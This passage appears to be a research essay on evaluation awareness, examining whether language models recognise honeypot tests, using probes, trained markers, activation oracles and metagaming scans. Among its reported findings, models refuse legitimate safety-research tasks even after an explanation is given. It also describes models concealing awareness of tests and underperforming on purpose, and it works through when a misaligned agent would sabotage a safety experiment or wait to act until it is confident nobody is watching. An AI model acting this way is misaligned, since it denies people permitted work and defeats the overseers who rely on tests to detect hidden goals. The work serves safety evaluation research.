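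The same doubt applies whenever a model talks about the scene as though it were real. If the coding agent writes that the engineer needs the scripts by noon, it may believe the engineer exists, or it may be playing along with the story.

### Reading the activations

Linear probes avoid the model's own account by reading its activations. Evaluators can build one from pairs of short statements, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Let *a*ᵢ⁺ be the activation at the end of the real-user statement in pair *i*, and *a*ᵢ⁻ the activation at the end of the evaluator statement. With *n* pairs, the probe direction is the average difference

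*v* = [(*a*₁⁺ − *a*₁⁻) + … + (*a*ₙ⁺ − *a*ₙ⁻)] / *n*

The evaluator scales *v* to length 1, then takes its dot product with the activation for a new prompt to get a score. A high score means the activation lies towards the real-user side.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built such probes from 16 pairs for six open-weight models. Every probe, at its best layer, separated real conversations from items in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. They then compared the probe with a judge's rating of how far each response stated awareness of a test, over 1,000 prompts from that benchmark. The correlation was at most 0.19 across all models and layers, and for four of the six models, the best random direction correlated more strongly with the judge's ratings than the probe did at its best layer.

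This does not show which of the two measures is wrong. The judge gave a score of zero to at least 93.9% of each model's responses, which left little variation for the probe to predict. Every prompt in the comparison also came from a test. The probe may have detected recognition that the models did not express, or it may have detected something else about the prompts.

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues used probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to estimate how authentic test prompts look to the model. The probes classed current deception evaluations as test-like. That is a reason to worry about honeypots, which test for similar conduct, but the probes may have been responding to layout, which Devbunova found a probe can learn. Even if the activations do distinguish tests from real use, that distinction may not affect the model's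 behaviour.

### Matched scenarios

Evaluators can also infer belief from conduct. They run two versions of a honeypot that differ in one cue, such as a file name that gives the test away, and compare how often the model tampers. Suppose, as before, that the model tampers with probability *d* in scenes it believes and never in what it takes for a test. If it believes the plain version with probability *q*₁ and the version with the cue with probability *q*₂, the tampering rates are *q*₁*d* and *q*₂*d*, and the difference between them is

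(*q*₁ − *q*₂)*d*

For an aligned model, *d* is zero, so the difference is zero however obvious the cue. Even for a misaligned model, a single rate can't show both how often the model believes the scene and how often it tampers when it does. A model that tampers in 8% of runs might believe the scene 10% of the time and tamper in 80% of those cases, or believe it 80% of the time and tamper in 10%. Comparing versions gives only the ratio *q*₁/*q*₂. If the rates are 8% and 2%, the model treated the plain version as real four times as often as the other, but it could have treated them as real 80% and 20% of the time, or 10% and 2.5%.

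The calculation also assumes that the cue changes only how real the scene looks. A note that logging is working again would break this assumption, because a misaligned model that treated the scene as entirely real might behave well to avoid detection.

The same design can test whether a model's talk of evaluations depends on more than recognizing them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied versions of a model saved during the training of o3. They told the model that it was being evaluated. In one variant, a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, a score below the threshold would. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first variant, where the model had a reason to underperform. The model had the same information about being tested in both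 variants, so how much it wrote about the test depended partly on what it could gain from thinking about it.

An aligned model's behaviour in a honeypot doesn't show whether it recognises the test, so researchers have trained models to show a harmless habit when they do. Hua and colleagues trained one to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. The habit is specific to coding, and the model also learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Donnelly and colleagues wanted a sign that would work across subjects and appear in response to the cues a model ordinarily notices.

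### A model trained to mark its suspicions

They built a model organism, which is a model trained to have a certain property so that researchers can study it under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on 164,470 invented documents about a company called Guild AI. In these documents, the company's X100 models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. The trained model learned to do this too, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test and whether to add the marker.

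To stop the organism from writing out this reasoning, Donnelly and colleagues collected its runs on ten benchmarks and on WildChat conversations. They had another model delete mentions of tests and markers, then trained the organism on the edited runs. They also trained it to prefer the edited runs to the originals, and to versions with the marker wrongly added or left out. Across 16 datasets, the share of judged traces with remarks that a question looked like a test fell from 10.1% to 3.4%, and the share with remarks about an intention to evaluate fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. At least 617 of the 714 judged traces that led to a marked answer contained neither kind of remark.

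The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the marker. In every column, the system prompt described the organism as an X100 model. In the last three columns, it also included a statement about the organism's situation.

| Dataset | Content | No statement | "Evaluated" | "Deployed" | "Not evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
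| TruthfulQA | Multiple-choice questions on common errors | 99.9 | 99.8 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| BBH | Reasoning problems | 63.2 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 0.9 |
| IFEval | Instructions with exact requirements | 2.8 | 51.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests | 2.6 | 93.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| StrongREJECT (AIM) | The same, with a jailbreak | 8.0 | 78.6 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
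| SG-Bench (original) | Harmful requests | 1.5 | 97.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| SG-Bench (jailbreak) | The same, with jailbreaks | 19.8 | 82.0 | 15.7 | 0.4 |
| SG-Bench (multiple choice) | Choosing the safe response | 18.9 | 66.7 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| SG-Bench (safety) | Judging another AI's answer | 1.1 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| AgentHarm | Harmful tasks with tools | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Agentic Misalignment | Chances to do harm inside a company | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
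| EvalAwareBench | Harmful requests with added test cues | 11.7 | 70.8 | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| Triggers | Harmful tasks with hints of a test | 4.8 | 87.9 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat | Real user requests | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

Donnelly and colleagues used the marker as a label for each answer and tested three ways of reading activations against those labels. They built all three methods on the original Qwen model, so none contained information about what the marker means, and they took the readings before the marker appeared.

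They tested ten linear probes, four derived from pairs of statements like those Heidari and colleagues used and six from passages in which the original model had mentioned being tested. They also tested the Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce later. They scored each activation by its weights on words about evaluation or deployment, and tried 22 ways of combining those weights. The last method, the Activation Oracle, is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation fed into it. They asked it whether the model believed it was being evaluated or deployed.

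The methods generally worked best just before the organism began to reason. The next table shows how well the best version of each method separated marked from unmarked runs at that point, measured by AUROC. Donnelly and colleagues used four datasets with enough runs of both kinds.

| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
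| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

None of these results is good enough to decide whether a model believed a particular honeypot was real. About one in twenty directions unrelated to testing would reach 0.692, and the best probe's median was below that. The four probes built from paired statements had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. The best version of the Activation Oracle scored only slightly above 0.580, the best result from the same model without the oracle training. On Triggers, where researchers had planted hints of a test, every method was close to chance.

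The BBH scores are particularly hard to interpret because a method can do well by detecting the wording of the task. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. The probe and the Jacobian Lens have more encouraging results on WildChat, where the methods had to separate real requests from one another.

### Whether the marker stands for belief

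These poor results count against the methods only to the extent that the marker shows what the organism recognised, and there is some evidence that it does. On MMLU, the marker appeared in 99.7% of answers, but in only 0.1% when the system prompt stated that nobody was evaluating the model. The questions were the same, so their format can't fully explain the marker. Telling the organism that it was deployed had little effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested.

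However, the organism may have followed these statements without making its own judgement. Its training documents contain a rule about when X100 models use the marker, and the system prompt states whether the condition holds. The organism could apply this rule as it would any other instruction.

The choice of training examples raises another doubt. Donnelly and colleagues kept benchmark runs only if the marker appeared in the answer, and WildChat runs only if it did not. The later training therefore included no benchmark item the model had taken for real use and no real request it had taken for a test. It rewarded the organism for marking benchmarks and leaving chats unmarked, which is the same distinction by source the marker was meant to improve on.

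The marker tracks some kinds of suspicion much better than others. When the original Qwen model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question, the organism marked its answer to the same prompt 72.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% when Qwen had not. When Qwen had suspected that someone intended to evaluate it, the organism used the marker only 10.6% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the remaining prompts. A model in the tampering scene would probably be suspicious of the scene's purpose, not the format of a question, so the marker may often miss its suspicion.

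Agentic Misalignment, the dataset closest to a honeypot, puts a model in a simulated company where it can take harmful actions such as blackmail. The original Qwen model voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated in 13.5% of the judged runs, but the organism marked only 0.2% of its answers. Even with a system prompt stating outright that it was being evaluated, the organism marked only 0.4%. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the low rates on agentic data to a format very different from that of the training data. A missing marker is therefore not evidence that the organism believed such a scenario was real.

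A probe that tracked suspicion of a scene's purpose could score badly against this marker and still be useful for honeypots. However, the study shows that three current methods cannot reliably detect recognition even in a setting that should favour them, because the organism relies on conspicuous cues. Researchers who wanted to use the same approach for the tampering scene would need a marker that at least responds when they tell a coding agent it is in a test.

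### Metagaming as a rival criterion

OpenAI's researchers instead study metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. For a model, it means reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the scenario's story. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, evaluation or deployment, and it may be wrong about what the scoring rewards.

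They adopted this broader category partly because they often could not answer the narrower question. In one test, a model under pressure to falsify logs mentioned both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same stretch of reasoning. There may have been no definite answer to which of the two it believed it was in.

During part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model showed explicit awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero in capability tests, but metagaming increased in both kinds of test. Searching only for statements about alignment tests would therefore have missed a wider change in how the model reasoned.

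Metagaming is relevant to honeypots because a honeypot has to look unwatched as well as real. The coding agent might believe that the engineer and the experiment are real but still worry that a hidden check will catch any change to the training script. A scan for metagaming should find this worry, which a scan for suspicion of a test could miss. A misaligned model could behave well either because it doubts the scenario is real or because it suspects it is being watched.

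But metagaming has serious limits as a replacement for credibility. OpenAI also found it in real use, in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's responses, and none of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. Metagaming also does not reliably lead to good behaviour. In a question-answering test that gives the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples between late capability training and the released o3, while misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

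The measure also depends on what the model writes. In the log-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model had begun to act well for good reasons or had learned not to write its metagaming down. During training, the model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the story, and noticing this took extensive manual reading.

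Metagaming can therefore help explain why a clean run might be misleading, but it cannot measure *q*, the chance that the model treated the scene as real. The table below compares it with the other measures.

| Measure | What it observes | Access needed | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scan for verbalised awareness | Written statements that the situation is a test | Reasoning and outputs | Mistakes silence for belief in the scene |
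| Scan for stated belief in details | Which people, data or mechanics the model treats as invented | Full reasoning, or at least written reports | Mistakes playing along for belief |
| Linear probes | Activation patterns that separate test prompts from real ones | Activations | Mistakes format or subject for recognition |
| Jacobian Lens and Activation Oracles | Words or answers that an activation favours | Weights and activations | Give an answer even when the activation does not reveal recognition |
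| Matched scenarios | Changes in conduct when one cue changes | Repeated runs of the model | Confuse belief with motive, and give no signal for an aligned model |
| Trained marker | A sign the model has learned to give when it recognises a test | Fine-tuning | Misses recognition in settings unlike its training data |
| Scan for metagaming | Written reasoning about rewards or oversight outside the story | Reasoning | Mistakes worry about monitoring for disbelief in the scene |

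## Why the ability to tell need not become belief or action

A perfect measure of whether the coding agent believed the scene was real could still disagree with its labelling score. An agent that labels transcripts almost perfectly might delete the line without ever doubting that the tampering scene is real, while a poor labeller might hold back because of a vague suspicion. What an agent believes and does also depends on what it pays attention to, how common it expects tests to be and what it stands to lose, and transcript classification measures none of these.

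### Whether the question comes up

An agent tidying scripts is busy reading the files, working out which functions call which, running the code and fixing what breaks. Its context also contains clues that the scene is a test, such as very tidy files and a conveniently timed gap in the logging, but the agent can do what the engineer asked without using them or considering whether the engineer exists. A probe question, by contrast, raises the possibility of a test and makes choosing between two answers the model's only task.

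Let *r* be the chance that, before it reaches the line, the agent considers whether the scene is a test, and let *s* be the chance that it concludes the scene is a test if it does. Assume that an agent that never considers the question acts as though the scene were real. The agent then treats the scene as a test with probability *rs* and as real with probability *q* = 1 − *rs*. A probe question sets *r* to 1, so labelling measures only *s*. Suppose a strong labeller has *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1, while a weaker one has *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8. The strong labeller treats the scene as a test 9% of the time, and the weaker one 40% of the time.

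Kissane and colleagues compared prompted and unprompted suspicion on similar material. When asked to judge realism, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked harmful WildChat conversations as less realistic than ordinary ones, although all of them were real. The researchers then had Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 reply to the first user message from harmful conversations. Both models voiced suspicion of a test at least once, but only in about 1% of replies overall. The comparison is loose, since the judge saw whole conversations and the replying models may have had suspicions they did not write down. Still, Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned a possible test unprompted, though it readily ranked such material as less realistic when asked.

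Open-weight models show a similar gap between their activations and their words. Heidari and colleagues, whose probes separated tests from real conversations, also steered four models by adding the probe's direction to their activations as they answered. Steering towards the evaluation side raised the average rating of stated awareness, on a scale from 0 to 3, by up to about 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and often returned nothing. The models may already have had the information, but in a form normally too weak to prompt a thought about tests. Steering may instead have created the thought, and strong steering can also damage a model's output in general.

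The separation also appeared in probes of Olmo's base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. In those models, it may reflect a difference between two kinds of writing more than any belief about the model's own situation.

A judge can also use clues that appear only when transcripts are compared. Kissane and colleagues asked a judge to find one audit among many real transcripts, and its reasoning included the fact that the audit was much longer than the others. They doubted that the judge associated unusual length with tests, and suspected that it was picking the odd one out. They preferred pairwise comparisons partly because these should make such shortcuts harder. The agent in the tampering scene sees only that scene, so it cannot use this method.

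Models differ in how often they consider whether they are being tested, and the rate can change during training. Li and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Opus once remarked during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to test it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in Apollo Research's scheming tests, and Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5's verbalised awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures cover only what the models wrote, but they suggest that *r* can change a great deal, so evaluators can't account for it by reducing labelling scores by a fixed factor.

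A model may also ask whether it is being tested and then drop the question. Souly and colleagues found that, in their sabotage scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The models often went on to perform the task and later reasoned confidently as if the scenario were real. For the tampering scene, the view that matters is the one the agent holds when it reaches the line.

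### Clues and expectations

Suppose the agent does consider the question and weighs the clues sensibly. Its conclusion still depends on how likely it thought a test was before it saw them. Let *Λ* be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clues are in a test than in real work. Bayes' rule gives

odds of a test after the clues = odds of a test before the clues × *Λ*

Suppose the tidy files and the gap in logging are, together, 20 times as likely in a test as in real use. The table shows four agents that see these same clues and differ only in how likely they thought a test was beforehand. All the numbers are illustrative.

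| Share of its work the agent expects to be tests | Odds before the clues | Odds after the clues | Probability of a test after the clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 20 to 999 | 2% |

The agents read the clues equally well, yet the first is almost certain that the scene is a test and the last hardly suspects it. A labelling exercise encourages the expectation in the top row. Exactly half the transcripts in a pairwise comparison are tests, which the judge knows, and the share in EvalDetectBench is 55%. Under those conditions, a model may honestly and with good reason answer "evaluation", then reasonably assume that a scene with the same clues is real when it meets one at work.

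AUROC cannot reveal this difference, because a change in expectation multiplies the odds for every transcript by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows the same problem in security systems, using a hypothetical detector that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of harmless interactions through. The detector's AUROC stays the same as attacks become rarer, but the share of its interventions that are correct falls from 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks to 8.3% when 0.1% are and 0.9% when 0.01% are.

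It is hard to say how often a sensible agent should expect a test. Tests may be a tiny share of all the coding work a model does but a large share of the occasions on which it finds an unmonitored script that controls a safety experiment. The agent could start from the share for all coding work and include the strange opportunity in *Λ* as evidence, or start from the share for such opportunities and leave the opportunity out of *Λ*. Done correctly, the two calculations agree. The agent will be too suspicious if it counts the opportunity in both places and too trusting if it counts it in neither.

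Models may not reason this way. Sonnet 4.5's realism ratings, for example, clustered near confident verdicts, while one would expect a careful weighing of mixed evidence to produce less certain ratings. But the calculation shows that two models could be equally skilled at labelling, reason without error and still disagree about whether the tampering scene is real.

### When doubt is enough to deter

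An agent that thinks the scene is probably real may still leave the line alone. Suppose a misaligned agent gains *G* if it deletes the line and the scene is real, and loses *L* if the scene is a test, because its developers retrain it or decide not to deploy it. Leaving the line alone gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the probability that the agent gives to a test, deleting the line has an expected value of

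(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

This is positive only when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from success (*L* = 9*G*), the threshold is 10%. The agent in the third row of the table puts the chance of a test at 17%, so it holds back even though it thinks the scene is probably real. If *L* = *G*, the threshold is 50%, and the same agent deletes the line. These ratios are invented too, and evaluators cannot directly observe an agent's actual ratio.

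Putting the two calculations together, the agent tampers only if

(odds of a test before the clues) × *Λ* < *G*/*L*

Labelling skill concerns only *Λ*, the part of this condition that comes from reading the clues. An agent that expects 1% of its work to be tests and has *L* = 9*G* would still tamper when the clues favour "test" by up to 11 to 1. An agent with the same stakes that starts from even odds would tamper only if the clues favoured real work by more than 9 to 1. A honeypot can therefore be good enough to catch the first agent but not the second.

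The possibility that a real scene is under surveillance can also deter the agent. Let *c* be the chance it assigns to being caught in a real scene, and suppose being caught there also brings a loss of *L*. The agent then compares the threshold with its total chance of being caught, *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. With a 5% chance of a test and a 6% chance of detection in real work, the total is 10.7%, just over the 10% threshold, though neither chance alone would reach it. This is one way to understand Souly and colleagues' warning that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

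Kissane and colleagues suggest that models might change their behaviour only when they are more than 99% confident that they are in deployment, or that they are in a test. In the calculation above, a model that needs 99% confidence that it is in deployment before it misbehaves has *L* = 99*G*, and one that misbehaves unless it is 99% sure it is in a test has *G* = 99*L*. A much more realistic honeypot could raise the first model's confidence that it is in deployment from 60% to 90% without changing its behaviour.

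The probability *p* is also narrower than the belief that a transcript "comes from an evaluation", because it concerns whether misconduct would bring a loss. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from a software engineering benchmark and a benchmark of professional tasks. P(eval) scores were between 0 and 0.05 when they asked about the motive behind the interaction, but above 0.89 for the same transcripts when they asked about its origin. A model can recognise that a task came from a collection of exercises and still treat the work as practical. Averaging the two answers does not give evaluators the probability that enters the agent's decision.

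The conclusion holds even if the model calculates none of this. Training could leave it with a habit of caution around sensitive files that has the same effect as a low threshold. For an aligned agent, *G* is zero or negative, so it leaves the line alone whatever it thinks of the scene. An agent that regards tests as harmless games has an *L* close to zero, so even near-certainty that the scene is a test would not deter it.

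### What a poor labelling score rules out

Li and colleagues' case for treating prompted classification as an upper bound on awareness is still reasonable, within limits. A probe question gives the model advantages that an agent busy with a task lacks, so a model that can't recognise the clues when asked is unlikely to recognise them unprompted.

A poor score for labelling a honeypot's transcripts is some evidence that the agent did not recognise the test, but a good score does not show that it did. The agent may never have considered the question, may have considered it and thought a test unlikely, or may have been sure of a test all along. Ahlqvist and colleagues more cautiously call prompted discrimination "likely closer to an upper bound" on unprompted awareness, and verbalised awareness a lower one. For some models, these bounds are so far apart that unprompted awareness could be at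 almost any level. GPT-5.5 picked out ordinary Petri audits in 99% of pairs but had very low rates of verbalised awareness, though the researchers could read its reasoning only some of the time.

Even a poor labelling score can give false reassurance that a honeypot is convincing, because the judge sees only a saved transcript, while the agent can investigate its surroundings. The agent in the tampering scene could list the other processes on its machine, compare file dates or try to reach a server that ought to exist. Any of these might expose the simulation. If the agent never looked, the transcript doesn't contain that evidence, and a judge will find it convincing. In another run of the same honeypot, the agent could look and discover that it is in a simulation.

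The way evaluators save transcripts can also make them more convincing. In Petri, the auditing model can roll a conversation back and try again, and Souly and colleagues note that it often does so when the target refuses or shows awareness of a test. Kissane and colleagues scored only the last branch of each audit for realism. A final branch may look believable partly because the auditor abandoned the branches in which the target noticed something wrong.

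The way Li and colleagues measure their upper bound is also in some tension with its purpose. They prompt the model instead of fine-tuning it to label transcripts, because they don't want to overestimate the capability. For an upper bound, however, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate. Their search for the best questions gets somewhat closer to eliciting the full capability, but a model might recognise clues that none of the questions in their pool brings out.

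Nayan and colleagues found evidence that a model's answers can miss information the model contains. They reworded prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and asked open-weight models to label them as evaluation or deployment. The accuracy of Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, well below chance. Yet a probe trained on its activations from the original prompts still separated the reworded ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. For nearly all the models tested, the best probe distinguished evaluation from deployment better than the model's own answers did. Labelling skill was not significantly correlated with the strength of this internal signal across models (−0.11).

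A model does not necessarily use a signal that researchers can decode from it, and Devbunova warns that probes which respond to format can make evaluators overestimate situational awareness. Nayan and colleagues did find some sign of use in another model. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along such a direction at three layers, it labelled every deployment prompt as an evaluation, while random directions of the same strength had no such effect. That experiment concerns answers to a direct question, so it does not show whether the signal influences an agent that nobody has asked. It does weaken the claim that a model which answers badly has no signal to act on, and the claim is weaker still if a model might answer dishonestly.

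### Suspicion of everything

The upper-bound argument also has a gap when a model suspects every transcript equally. Suppose a model answers "evaluation" to nine out of ten probe questions about every transcript, real or simulated. It cannot rank the tests above the real work, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a model that takes every transcript to be real. An evaluator who looked only at that score would conclude that the model found the tampering scene believable, when it believes none of the scenes.

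In the odds calculation, *Λ* is 1 if a model cannot tell tests from real work, so the model keeps the expectation it began with. A model that expected 1% of its work to be tests still gives the scene a 1% chance of being a test, and one that expected 95% still gives it a 95% chance. Poor labelling shows that the scene did little to change the model's expectation, but evaluators also need to know what that expectation was.

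Real models make errors of this kind. In a study by Kissane and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 confidently rated some genuine Claude Code sessions as tests, even though they were low-stakes work with no opportunity for sabotage that could explain the suspicion.

However, Sonnet 4.5 is more suspicious of real harmful requests than of ordinary coding, so it is most suspicious of the kind of material that honeypots contain.

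Evaluators can guard against the simplest version of the mistake by reporting how often a model answers "evaluation" for real transcripts alongside its AUROC. Souly and colleagues did something close to this with questions after the transcript, and found similar rates of "evaluation" answers for real coding sessions and for simulations of the same tasks. Equal rates show that the model treats the two alike, but not whether it trusts both or doubts both. The rates themselves therefore matter as well as the gap between them, although the question can inflate the rates by priming the model.

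### Suspicion from the task and suspicion from the environment

Souly and colleagues separate two sources of suspicion. Task-driven awareness comes from the task the scenario gives the model, and environment-driven awareness comes from how the simulation behaves, including its users and tool outputs. In the tampering scene, an unwatched chance to ruin a safety experiment would be suspicious even on a real company's machine. A configuration file that contradicts an earlier command would reveal the simulation even if the engineer had asked only for a spelling correction.

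Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the environment from that of the task by having a language model summarise each real coding session as a task for the simulation, so that the real and simulated versions involved the same kind of task. The near-chance labelling described earlier came from this comparison. That result suggests that the models' greater suspicion of the sabotage scenarios came mostly from the task.

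The environment is again a problem with newer models. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, built an audit around it, and paired the audit with the original session, so that both had the same task. A perfect simulation would be judged the real session in about half the pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, audits made with the more successful of the two techniques used alone were judged real in fewer than 20%. The two studies differ in their simulations, models and pairing of transcripts, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from better detection by the newer models.

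Evaluators can reduce environment-driven suspicion with better tools and more realistic files. Task-driven suspicion may be unavoidable, as Souly and colleagues point out, because many of the risks that worry evaluators arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do. A model that knows this has good reason to doubt any scenario involving such work, however realistic.

### A believed test and a representative test

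Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven suspicion need not invalidate an evaluation. If models meet the same distribution of tasks in deployment, those tasks should arouse the same suspicion there, so behaviour in the test should still represent behaviour in deployment. The agent may leave the line alone in the tampering scene because it thinks the scene is a test, but it would also leave a real unmonitored training script alone if it thought that was a test.

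A believed honeypot is therefore different from a representative one. A honeypot is believed if the agent takes the scene to be real, and representative if the agent would act the same way in the real situation that the honeypot imitates. The table uses invented probabilities for a misaligned agent that tampers whenever it thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it is being tested.

| Chance of a test, according to the agent in the honeypot | Chance of a test, according to the agent in the real situation | Conduct in the honeypot | Conduct in the real situation |
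|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Tampers | Tampers |
| 60% | 60% | Leaves the line alone | Leaves the line alone |
| 60% | 5% | Leaves the line alone | Tampers |
| 5% | 60% | Tampers | Leaves the line alone |

The honeypot is representative in the first two rows, but the agent believes it is real only in the first. The third row is the dangerous case because the agent can recognize the test from flaws in the simulation, so a clean run does not show what it would do in deployment. In the last row, evaluators have made the honeypot more believable than the real situation, for instance by toning down the opportunity to tamper, so the test overstates how often the agent would tamper.

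Souly and colleagues saw refusals carry over from simulation to real use. In their scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they called inappropriate or concerning. Sonnet 4.5 then twice refused to help the researchers with their own work. It refused to format text describing the test scenarios, and it refused to alter transcripts so that models would report being in deployment when they were in a test. It agreed to the second request only after a researcher wrote a file explaining why the work mattered, and Opus refused even with the file. These two incidents are anecdotal, and open refusal is very different from covert sabotage, but they show that behaviour in a suspicious-looking test can also appear in real work.

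The argument depends on the tasks being the same, which evaluators can rarely check for work that models do not yet do. It also requires more than equal average suspicion. Deployment might include a few situations in which the agent has overwhelming evidence that a scene is real, such as a long history with a colleague or public news that confirms the results of its actions. Suppose its suspicion is 17% in most real work but 1% in those few situations. An agent that tampers only when its suspicion is below 10% will then tamper only in those situations. A honeypot that reproduces the usual 17% would match most of deployment but miss all the harm, because the agent could wait until it was confident that a situation was real.

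To find out whether a honeypot adds suspicion of its own, evaluators need real transcripts that already look suspicious. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that continue from real sessions. The comparison set holds 30 other real sessions, 20 benign and ten labelled for misaligned behaviour, so a judge cannot treat misbehaviour as proof of a test. The researchers calculate a realism win rate for each original session and for the audit that continues it, and focus mainly on the gap. If an original session and its continuation each win only 20% of their comparisons, the audit has added no visible signs of a test, even though its win rate is far below 50%.

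A gap of zero between the audit and its source would support the claim that they look equally real, but the measure still relies on what a judge says when asked. Its value also depends on the safety claim. An evaluator can use a test that the agent doubts to forecast its conduct, provided the agent has the same doubts in deployment and keeps them. Such a test reveals almost nothing about whether the agent has hidden goals, because an aligned agent and a misaligned one would both pass up the chance to misbehave.

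## Whether labels track unprompted behaviour across models and scenarios

Researchers have compared labelling skill with models' written suspicion that they are being tested, refusals, and reward hacking, where a model passes a task's checks without doing what the user asked. None of these behaviours is covert sabotage in a honeypot. Some comparisons run several models through the same scenarios, while others keep the model the same and change how real the scenario looks.

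### Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. It spent three working days on an early version of the model, mainly to see whether it would sabotage safety research inside an AI company, and compared it with two earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reprints AISI's summary, which contains these figures:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
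|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unasked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the evaluation from a pair of transcripts | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refuses safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Unprompted mentions of evaluation fell by about four fifths from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while recognition of individual evaluations more than tripled. AISI found no sabotage by Opus 4.6.

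The jump from 12.5% to 45.5% probably overstates the gain in labelling skill. These figures count only correct "evaluation" answers, and AISI doesn't report how often the models also called real conversations evaluations. A model that had become readier to answer "evaluation" would also score higher. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because the model has to pick one of each pair, and on those the score rose only from 72% to 80%.

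A rough calculation shows how much the two results differ if a model uses the same impression of a transcript in both tasks, and its impressions of evaluations and of real use follow two bell curves of equal width. A rise in pairwise accuracy from 72% to 80% would then lift recognition of single evaluations from 12.5% to about 22%, if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. The rest of the rise in recognition would come from a greater readiness to say "evaluation". That readiness isn't labelling skill, but it could still matter in a honeypot, since a model that needs less evidence to suspect a test may doubt more scenarios without being asked.

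Donnelly and colleagues point out that mentions may have fallen because Opus 4.6 recognised fewer tests while it worked, or because it recognised at least as many but wrote about fewer of them.

The rate at which a model mentions the test is the share of runs in which it recognises the test, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it writes this down. Suppose Opus 4.5 recognised the test in 20% of runs and wrote about it in 55% of those, which gives 11%. AISI counted mentions in 2.3% of Opus 4.6's runs. If Opus 4.6 wrote down its suspicions just as often as Opus 4.5, it recognised the test in only about 4% of runs. If its unprompted recognition instead rose in step with its answers to the direct question, it recognised the test in about 73% of runs and mentioned it in about 3% of those. Opus 4.6 would have found the scenarios credible in about 96% of runs in the first case and 27%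 in the second.

Anthropic favours the second reading. It describes Opus 4.6 as good at distinguishing evaluations from deployment but "not consistently forthright about this awareness". Part of its evidence comes from a contrived blackmail scenario. Anthropic's researchers sampled the model's activations at 50 random tokens in each response and had an activation oracle describe each sample. They counted the model as aware in a run if any of the 50 descriptions suggested it was thinking about being evaluated. By this measure, the model was aware in a very high proportion of runs, including many in which it expressed no suspicion in writing.

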